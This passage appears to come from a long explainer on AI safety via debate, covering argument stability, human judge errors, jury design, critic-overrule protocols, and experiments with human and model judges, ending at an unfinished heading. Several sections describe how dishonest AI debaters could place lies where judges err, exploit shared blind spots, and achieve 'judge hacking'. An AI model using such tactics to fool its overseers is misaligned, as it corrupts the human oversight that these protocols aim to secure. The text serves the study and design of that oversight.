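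Under the new definition, extra evidence for each step does not make a chain stable, for the same reason that asking several people about each clause did not make the legal contract robust. If a program has 1,000 functions that must all be correct, ρ is at least 1,000, however many tests each function has. Independent tests protect against honest mistakes, which would rarely affect most tests of the same function, but not against a proposer that chooses where to lie.

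A claim that tolerates some failures has a lower ρ. Suppose the proposer claims that a program works on at least 90% of 1,000 typical inputs, and states that it works on 990 of them. At least 91 of those 990 results would have to be wrong to make the claim false, so ρ is about 11. But a program with a security hole that only one unusual input can trigger would also satisfy this claim. The protocols are therefore better at showing that a program usually works than at showing that it contains no fatal bug.

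To add up pieces of evidence, the judge also needs to know whether they are independent. Ten tests that all rely on the same outdated documentation provide little more evidence than one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the judge about each piece separately cannot establish independence, and they leave open how to establish it in general.

An honest proposer needs only one stable argument for its answer, and training would reward it for finding one, but nobody knows how often such an argument exists. Barnes saw another possible solution, a protocol that can detect when debaters would quickly notice which part of an argument was wrong. They would notice this quickly in the proof of a primality test but not in the list of intervals. Neither protocol makes this distinction.

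Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments are available. The debaters would argue about whether a textbook proof, which the judge could not see, uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's author would more naturally have chosen the proof in the book. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like.

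## When the human gets the narrow check wrong

Most of the guarantees described so far treat the judge's answer to the final claim as correct by definition. If a real judge gets that claim wrong, the debate gives the wrong verdict even if every earlier round went as planned. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input as a key assumption, along with the absence of obfuscated arguments. People's answers must reward correct claims reliably enough on the questions they actually face in debates. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness of debate.

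### Random errors and shared ones

Suppose each judge gets 10% of final claims wrong. If the errors are independent lapses of attention, the majority of three judges is wrong only when at least two of them slip on the same claim. The chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. With 11 judges, it falls to about 0.03%.

Now suppose the 10% comes from a shared misconception, such as the belief that a library's documentation always describes the installed version. One judge still gets 10% of claims wrong, and so does a panel of any size. Measuring one judge's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases, because that accuracy is 90% in both.

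Many claims fall somewhere in between. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of misjudging a particular claim, a majority of three judges gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges about 98% of the time. This is the reverse of the usual case of the Condorcet jury theorem, in which each member is more likely to be right than wrong and a large jury is almost always right. Each panel member must therefore be right more than half the time on the particular claim being judged, which an average of 90% over many claims does not ensure.

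Random errors can still do damage when a protocol runs many debates about one answer. In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, with ρ = 4 and five rounds, developers run about 3,070 debates and reject the answer if the proposer loses even one. A judge who errs at random on 1% of final claims would make an honest proposer lose about 31 of them. The developers could fix this with little extra work by sending each lost claim to five more judges. If each of the five also errs at random 1% of the time, their majority would wrongly confirm a loss only about once in 100,000 times, and the developers would reject a correct answer about once in 3,000 times. Extra judges don't help if they all share the first judge's mistake.

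### How debaters can aim for mistakes

A judge's average error rate matters much less once a debater can choose which claim the judge sees. Suppose a dispute reaches one of 1,024 final claims through ten choices between two branches, and the judge would get ten of those claims wrong. If the choices were random, the judge would err about 1% of the time. But a critic that makes all ten choices can reach any final claim. Even if the proposer's answer is correct and the judge would wrongly reject only one of the 1,024 claims, a dishonest critic that knows which one can win every debate.

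A dishonest proposer can choose where to lie, even though it can't choose the path. In the dispute about a 1,024-step computation, it could make its only error at a step where the judge would accept a wrong result. An honest critic would then lose the dispute even after tracing the error to that step.

Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in a 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that what matters is the judge's worst-case performance across all the claims a hostile debater could reach, not the average.

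During training, each verdict gives the debaters a little more information about the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes judge hacking as the default outcome of training current models with debate, unless developers restrict the debaters.

### Persuasion when an opponent can reply

A debater might also cause errors by making a weak argument sound strong. Studies of one-sided persuasion can't show how well this would work in a debate, where the opponent can reply. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in a debate format in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

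The researchers used language models to write debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented some facts, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit one of four human weaknesses: relying too much on early information, trusting longer arguments, trusting professional-sounding jargon, or overlooking logical fallacies. They did this for the truthful side in some debates and the untruthful side in others. Then 369 people each read one debate and chose who they thought was the culprit, with a small bonus for getting it right.

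The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. The result shows that presentation can decide some verdicts, but not that it favours liars, since either side could use the techniques.

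However, the other side's text was unchanged from the original debate, so its rebuttal answered the plain version of the argument and could not point out the jargon or the fallacy. The study therefore doesn't show how well these techniques would work against an opponent that responds to them. They might work less well, since the 88 participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But those participants identified the rewritten side after giving their verdict, and they may have been more careful readers anyway.

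The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away. This selection could make the average effect larger than a typical attempt would produce, but training would also select for successful techniques, and from far more attempts.

Participants in this study judged a whole case at once, whereas a judge in a recursive debate sees one narrow claim, which should leave less room for rhetoric. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This fits the idea that attention to specific facts helps, though Liu and colleagues did not test whether directing people to such facts would make them more accurate. Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, compared with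 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge.

### The case for diverse juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that juries could reduce judge hacking, especially if their members are diverse. Suppose each judge has blind spots that cover 10% of the 1,024 final claims, or about 102 claims. If three judges have identical blind spots, a debater can still fool the majority on all 102. If their blind spots are unrelated, at least two judges will be wrong together on only about 29 claims. With 11 such judges, the expected number of claims that fool a majority is 0.3, so a debater would usually have none to exploit.

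The jury of three cuts the average error rate by almost three quarters, but it gives little protection against a debater that can find the checks the jury gets wrong, because the debater needs only one. Guarding against such a debater requires a jury that is both large and diverse.

People's blind spots are never completely unrelated, since people learn from the same textbooks and share many cognitive biases. If nearly everyone misjudges the same ten of the 1,024 claims, no jury will correct those errors. Irving gives the example of automated safety research, for which many organisations plan to use scalable oversight. People in the field love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and a jury of safety researchers might share that optimism. Outsiders might not, but they would know less about the subject and could be wrong more than half the time on technical claims.

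Irving also points out that if such biases would lead judges to the wrong conclusion even after they examined every branch of an argument, a debate that perfectly predicts their conclusion will also be wrong.

Designers of juries also have to decide how to combine the members' answers. *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI's research agenda on the weaknesses of human supervision, asks whether developers should give more weight to confident judgments or to people whose confidence has proved accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human panels were most accurate when votes were weighted by confidence. The agenda also asks whether judges should discuss a claim before they vote. Discussion can help if one member has noticed something the others missed, but it can also spread one member's mistake to the rest, so their errors are no longer independent.

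### Letting the critic overrule some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about UK AISI's work, proposes changing the protocol instead of the judge. It assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may then overrule a limited number of answers:

1. The critic commits to a rule that marks certain questions.
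2. The verifier draws sample questions to check that the rule marks no more than a share ε of them.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, the critic can replace the human answer with any answer it likes.

An honest critic can mark the questions people get wrong, so a proposer can no longer win by hiding a lie in them. A dishonest critic can overrule correct answers, so an honest proposer needs an argument that survives some wrong answers. For debaters with unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when such an argument exists. For example, a critic that can overrule ten of 1,024 human answers can defeat a conclusion that requires every answer to be "yes", but not one that requires a majority if 700 of them are "yes". The requirement that an argument survive some wrong answers resembles the stability requirement of prover-estimator debate, but it protects against the judge's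 errors as well as the debaters' doubts.

The complete rule could be too large to write down, so the post borrows the idea behind cross-examination. The verifier saves a copy of the critic after the critic has seen the main question, then asks the copy whether it would reject a particular answer. The verifier resets the copy each time to keep the rule consistent. The drawback is that the copy must have considered very many possible questions in advance.

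A harder problem is what the share ε refers to. It could be a share of the questions people normally encounter, or of the questions that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose people misjudge one in a thousand ordinary questions. Debaters could learn to ask only those questions, and the judge would then always be wrong. Developers can observe which questions the trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

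A reader of the post pointed out the opposite danger. Any one dispute involves human answers to only a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If ε is 0.1% and the verifier samples from a million questions, the critic can mark 1,000 of them. If a pull request depends on 200 human answers, the critic can overrule all 200 and defeat any honest proposer.

Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers to compare against. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary judgments with those of larger teams with more expertise and time. That would reveal many errors, but not those the larger teams also make. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This would set ε by how much error the system can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

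### Two error rates in each round

Zhang and colleagues include the judge's mistakes in the proof itself. In their model, a person questions a single AI system that defends a claim, with no critic. Each round involves a check with two error rates: the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and the chance that the person performs the check incorrectly. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out, and accepts it once enough checks have passed to reach a threshold set in advance.

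If the two error rates stay within known bounds, the person can set the threshold so that the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most a chosen δ, whatever the AI system does. If enough rounds are available, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the system answers adequately and the person checks correctly in every round.

For example, multiplying two large matrices by hand takes a long time, but Freivalds' test can check a claimed product much faster. It multiplies the claimed product and the original matrices by a random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each test. A wrong product then passes one test with a probability of at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51, and a correct product passes with a probability of at least 0.98.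 The table compares this person with one who makes mistakes in 10% of tests, when a product must pass every test to be accepted.

| Tests | Wrong product accepted, 2% mistakes | Correct product accepted, 2% mistakes | Wrong product accepted, 10% mistakes | Correct product accepted, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 51% | at least 98% | at most 55% | at least 90% |
| 5 | at most 3.5% | at least 90% | at most 5.0% | at least 59% |
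| 10 | at most 0.1% | at least 82% | at most 0.3% | at least 35% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | at least 67% | below 0.001% | at least 12% |

More tests quickly rule out wrong matrix products, even when the person checking is careless, but each extra test is another chance to reject a correct one. Longer reviews tire people and leave less effort for each check. Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks can meet the targets for both kinds of error while one large check with the same total effort cannot, which depends on how much easier each small check is. In their matrix example, which uses assumed difficulty levels, five random tests met both targets and direct multiplication did not.

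The theory takes the error rates as given and requires them to hold after any conversation the AI system might produce. An average error rate isn't enough, because the system's answers could steer the person towards questions they tend to get wrong. Choosing checks at random limits this steering. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who reviews a conference schedule by checking one of its J requirements at random, which exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J.

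If a schedule has 1,000 requirements (J = 1,000) and only one fails, a person needs about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Over that many checks, a person who wrongly fails even 0.1% of good requirements would reject a correct schedule about 95% of the time. If a critic pointed to the conflict, the person would need to check only one requirement. But a dishonest critic could point to whichever requirement the person is most likely to misread. The researchers' simulations used language models in place of people, so they don't estimate how often people make mistakes.

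### Small claims that need context

Some claims look small enough to check on their own but depend on text elsewhere. A lease might require a tenant to give notice 60 days before leaving. But if, under a definition 40 pages earlier, notice counts only once the landlord has acknowledged it, the landlord can keep the tenant indefinitely by never acknowledging it. A judge who sees only the notice clause would probably approve it, and so would a whole panel of judges who see only that clause.

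Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their answers about individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A critic can solve the lease problem by quoting the definition, which gives the judge only one more sentence to read. This works when the missing context is a specific passage and the critic knows where it is. It works less well when the context is spread across a field. For example, whether a research result is surprising depends on what specialists expected, and a judge may need years of reading to know that. The debaters can split the question into claims about what earlier papers found, but someone still has to decide how much each paper matters, which requires the same background. Giving the judge all the relevant context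 would recreate the large question that debate was supposed to avoid.

### Questions without an agreed answer

Two careful judges could each read the entire lease, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether the notice clause is fair to tenants. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists plural and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased and context-sensitive judgment.

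Doubly-efficient debate represents this kind of disagreement as the probability that a rater would say "yes", but that probability depends on who the raters are. Suppose 80% of landlords and 40% of tenants would call the clause fair. A jury drawn equally from both groups would usually approve it, while a jury of tenants would usually reject it. Diverse judges can correct one another's mistakes on factual questions, but on questions about values, whoever selects the jury has a large influence on the answer.

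Much of the theory leaves such questions out. The debate safety case covers technical questions about AI research and excludes value judgments. UK AISI's agenda assumes that an output's quality can be known in principle, and Zhang and colleagues consider only statements that are definitely true or false.

Value judgments can be hard to keep out of a debate that starts with a technical question, such as whether a function returns the right value. A debater losing that argument could try to move the dispute to whether the pull request is worth the complexity it adds, a question on which nobody could show that the judge was wrong.

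## Experiments with human judges

Several teams have shown debates to human judges and counted how often the judges picked the right answer. These experiments are simpler than the games in the theory. Two debaters argue for two given answers, one right and one wrong, and the judge reads everything they write before choosing. Nobody splits the question into sub-claims or narrows the dispute to a final claim. The experiments therefore test whether competing advocates help a person find the truth, but not whether narrowing the dispute works.

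### Two early studies that found no gain

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers read each story and wrote a short argument for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, each with one to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any quotations or arguments that came with it. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

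The two arguments did not respond to each other, which might be why they didn't help. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each. It used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with just the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, which is not a significant difference. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Under this scoring, judges gave wrong answers 13.7% of the time without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

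In both studies the judges could search the story themselves, so they depended less on the debaters than someone supervising a stronger system would.

### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted. This information asymmetry makes the judge weaker than the debaters even if all three are equally clever. Because the stories are fiction, judges could almost never guess the answer from general knowledge.

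The 19 participants took turns as judges and debaters. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. A consultant, who argued alone, could write twice as much, so the judge got the same amount of text per round in both formats. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then a leading language model, in place of the human experts.

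| Who argued | Judge right after debate | Judge right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

The ten-point difference with human experts is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference with GPT-4 is not. Human debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did, repeated quotations it had already used, and was bad at lying. Adding an opponent helped little because judges could already spot most of GPT-4's lies. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

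The researchers collected the four sets of data under different conditions. They introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that time. Judges also varied a lot in accuracy. The two most accurate judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models helped human judges answer questions about stories they could not read in full. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one a judge would probably find most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges and, after training, kept the 21 who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well. In the final test, the judges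 made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The researchers estimated that people who could read the whole story would be right at least 89% of the time.

Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because a judge can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever is still unclear. Judges most often chose the wrong answer because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Michael and colleagues found the same weakness in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong. In 25% of those debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

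### What a quotation can settle

In both studies, a program checked every quotation against the story and marked the exact matches, so the judge could be certain the story contained those words. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with evidence verified this way. Without that check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was right.

A quotation can seem to support an answer without showing that the answer is right. In the two-turn study, one question was what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The right answer was delivering its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's line that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, which doesn't show who the masters are.

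The honest writer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but an opponent who has read the story could disprove it with one. If the opponent doesn't, the judge has good reason to believe the claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why their debaters needed less evidence than their consultants.

The gains might still come mainly from retrieval, with debaters finding the few relevant sentences in a text the judge hasn't read. In the single-turn study, the quotations helped but the arguments did not. The amount of evidence can't fully explain the gains, because the human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and the debaters only 3.5%. The choice of evidence also matters. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent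 in a debate would have quoted.

Retrieval helps when nobody has time to read everything. It helps less when the judge could read the whole text and still not understand it, as with a pull request in an unfamiliar programming language. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage over the judge was having more information, and that future systems may also be better at reasoning.

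### Judges who already hold a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have opinions before the debate starts. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. Each judged several true-or-false claims, drawn from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. General opinions don't settle such claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may still be unsure whether homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones.

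GPT-4o argued both sides and had relevant sources to cite. The judge gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

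Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Overall, judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but most of that gap comes from mainstream judges, who became less accurate after consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2). Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, although they were overconfident in both formats.

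The largest study of this kind, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, will appear at NeurIPS 2026. It analysed the verdicts of 507 people in five experiments: a consultancy, a debate, a debate followed by a question on a related point, a discussion among several people who had read the same debate, and a discussion between one person and two language models.

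The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. In one example, participants first said whether they thought humans had developed supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two statements about the 1970s: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither had a hidden text to quote from. The honest debater mentioned Concorde, and the dishonest one replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account was more plausible.

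| Experiment | Judges | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.56% | 58.43% | 1.0 |

The researchers adjusted the p-values for the number of tests they ran. In the first experiment, the debate corrected 19 judges and misled four. In the second, the consultant corrected 16 and misled 18, yet raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

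The judges started below 50% because the researchers wanted about half of them to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. They removed some responses at random where a group was unbalanced. Judges with a false belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and the others from 61.7% to 70.2%. If only one judge in ten had started with the false belief, the same improvements would average about 10 percentage points instead of 16.

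The evidence that judges improved is stronger than the evidence for their final accuracy of 57.6%. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may have ended up no better than chance. The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, but a rough calculation from the published counts gives an interval from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. The debate group improved by about 19 points more, but the consultancy group started 10 points higher and had fewer mistakes to correct.

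The third experiment tested whether a debate also corrects beliefs it did not directly address. After the debate about the 1970s, for example, the judge might answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because accuracy was 58.43%, nearly the same as after an ordinary debate. However, this was not significantly better than guessing. The difference between the two experiments could also be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

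Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence the verdict. But this means the results come from complete beginners, whereas Khan and colleagues trained their judges for weeks. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

### Votes and discussions

The previous section described a theoretical case for juries, and Carro and colleagues provide some of the first measurements of how human panels judge debates. They sorted 216 people from three of the experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and counted their votes afterwards, rather than convening juries to vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements are significant (p = .028).

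Most of that improvement came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 58.6% of the time after the debate. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right about 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed. Voting added about four points and weighting by confidence added about three more, though with 72 groups these small differences could easily be chance.

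A panel's starting beliefs mattered much more. The unweighted majority was right 83.3% of the time after the debate when most members began with the true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time when most began with the false one. This pattern is expected when members share the same errors.

Discussion did not improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, people who had read the same debate talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

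Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate, 74.0% were right. Confidence was also useful in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and right on 94% of those. Developers could discard uncertain verdicts from training, as long as the remaining questions still covered the kinds of behaviour they wanted to train.

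### The same debates with models as judges

Khan and colleagues also gave the debates to GPT-4 Turbo as a judge that could not see the story. It was right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither, and it did worse than the human judges in every format.

The researchers used model judges to test what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters of different strengths and measured how often each won when defending the right answer and the wrong one. Stronger debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the right answer, and judges became more accurate. Stronger consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. These results support the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when both sides can produce verified quotations. However, all the models had been trained in ways that encourage honesty,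 and they may have been unusually poor liars. The researchers also made them more persuasive by selecting among their arguments, which is a much weaker pressure than training them to win.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, most model judges gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could probably already answer most of the questions, so debate could help them only a little and might mislead them. Debate could help Khan's model judges much more because they had never seen the relevant passages.

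To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers told some models in advance what to believe. Debate helped some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it tended to strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief, whether true or false. The researchers had told the model both to maintain its assigned view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, which may have confused the result. Rahman and colleagues had better results from a similar method. After debates, GPT-4o playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

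Larger panels of models were no more accurate than small ones. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus. A model that disagreed with the other two often switched to their answer, whether or not its own was right. Panels of seven that combined different models with assigned personalities improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. The experiment varied both at once, so it's unclear which of them helped.

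### A consultant that has to be wrong half the time

In all the comparisons with consultancy, the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, a choice that favours debate. Michael and colleagues did this to give both formats even odds, and to represent a worst case of ordinary training, in which a system has learned to defend falsehoods convincingly. But they acknowledge that a real system might be right more than half the time. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open Consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites, proposes letting the untrusted system choose which answer to argue for.

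The published figures show roughly how much this matters. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for the wrong answer. If they argued for the wrong answer in half of all sessions, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest consultants. For the COVID-19 study, the accuracy in each case can be calculated from the published breakdown.

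| Study | Consultant right | Consultant wrong | Debate | Consultancy catches up if the consultant is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | about 88% | 60% | 84% | about 86% of the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 37% | 70% | about 70% of the time |

The last column is calculated as if judges would trust a more reliable consultant no more than they trusted this one. In practice they would probably trust it more, and consultancy would catch up sooner.

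So debate's ten-point advantage comes largely from how often the consultant had to lie. Debate still protects judges better when the system is wrong. Suppose a system answers 100 questions like those in the COVID-19 study and gets 90 right. If judges performed as they did in the study, they would reject about seven of the ten wrong answers after a debate and about four after a consultancy. But they would also reject about 27 of the 90 right answers after a debate and about 14 after a consultancy. Whether debate is the better choice depends on how much more harm it does to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

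Human judges were more accurate with debate than unaided, a comparison that doesn't depend on the consultant. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues, and from 63% to 70% in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from the debaters answering each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had a model judge both debates and pairs of consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work. On easier questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with two separate consultants and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, and rebuttal added 0.3 points on easier questions and 3.7 on harder ones. The studies with human judges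 did not include this comparison. The closest was the single-turn study of 2022, whose judges read two independent arguments and gained nothing from them, but those judges could also look at the story.

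## What a single critique adds, and when

If rebuttals add as little as the comparison with separate consultants suggests, a shorter procedure might provide most of the benefit of debate. One system gives an answer, a second criticises it once, and the judge decides. OpenAI researchers tested this kind of critique as an aid to human reviewers in 2022 and 2024, and a study from May 2026 compared a single critique with a longer debate.

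### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to point out flaws in such summaries. People then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of texts roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help they found about 50% more flaws.

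Many of the extra flaws were minor omissions. In a harder test, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. But because readers made more criticisms with help, the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

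A critic can help a judge only if it can explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models detect flaws that they fail to explain. A model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, and a person judged how serious the criticised flaw was. If the first method picks better answers, the model has probably detected problems that its critiques leave out.

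The first method did better on summaries and on a type of logic puzzle, and the second did better on addition and reading comprehension. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap on summaries stayed about the same. One possible explanation is that a model could recognise a careless writer's style and give the summary a low score without identifying any particular flaw.

The critic in the prime-number debate has the same difficulty in an extreme form.

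### Critics trained to find bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and training rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that the contractors would rate highly. Because the contractors knew about the planted bug, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it.

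CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, and even ordinary ChatGPT caught more than they did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. The reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. These bugs were easier for people than the planted ones, because a person had already caught each of them once.

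The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique confirmed a serious problem in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the scores of only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount. This comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. For about three quarters of those answers, the critique did not lead the rater to lower the score substantially.

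In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than ChatGPT but many more than people did. The tested code was also short, and the paper acknowledges that supervising future agents will require methods that help people understand long and complex tasks.

### A critic that is free to agree

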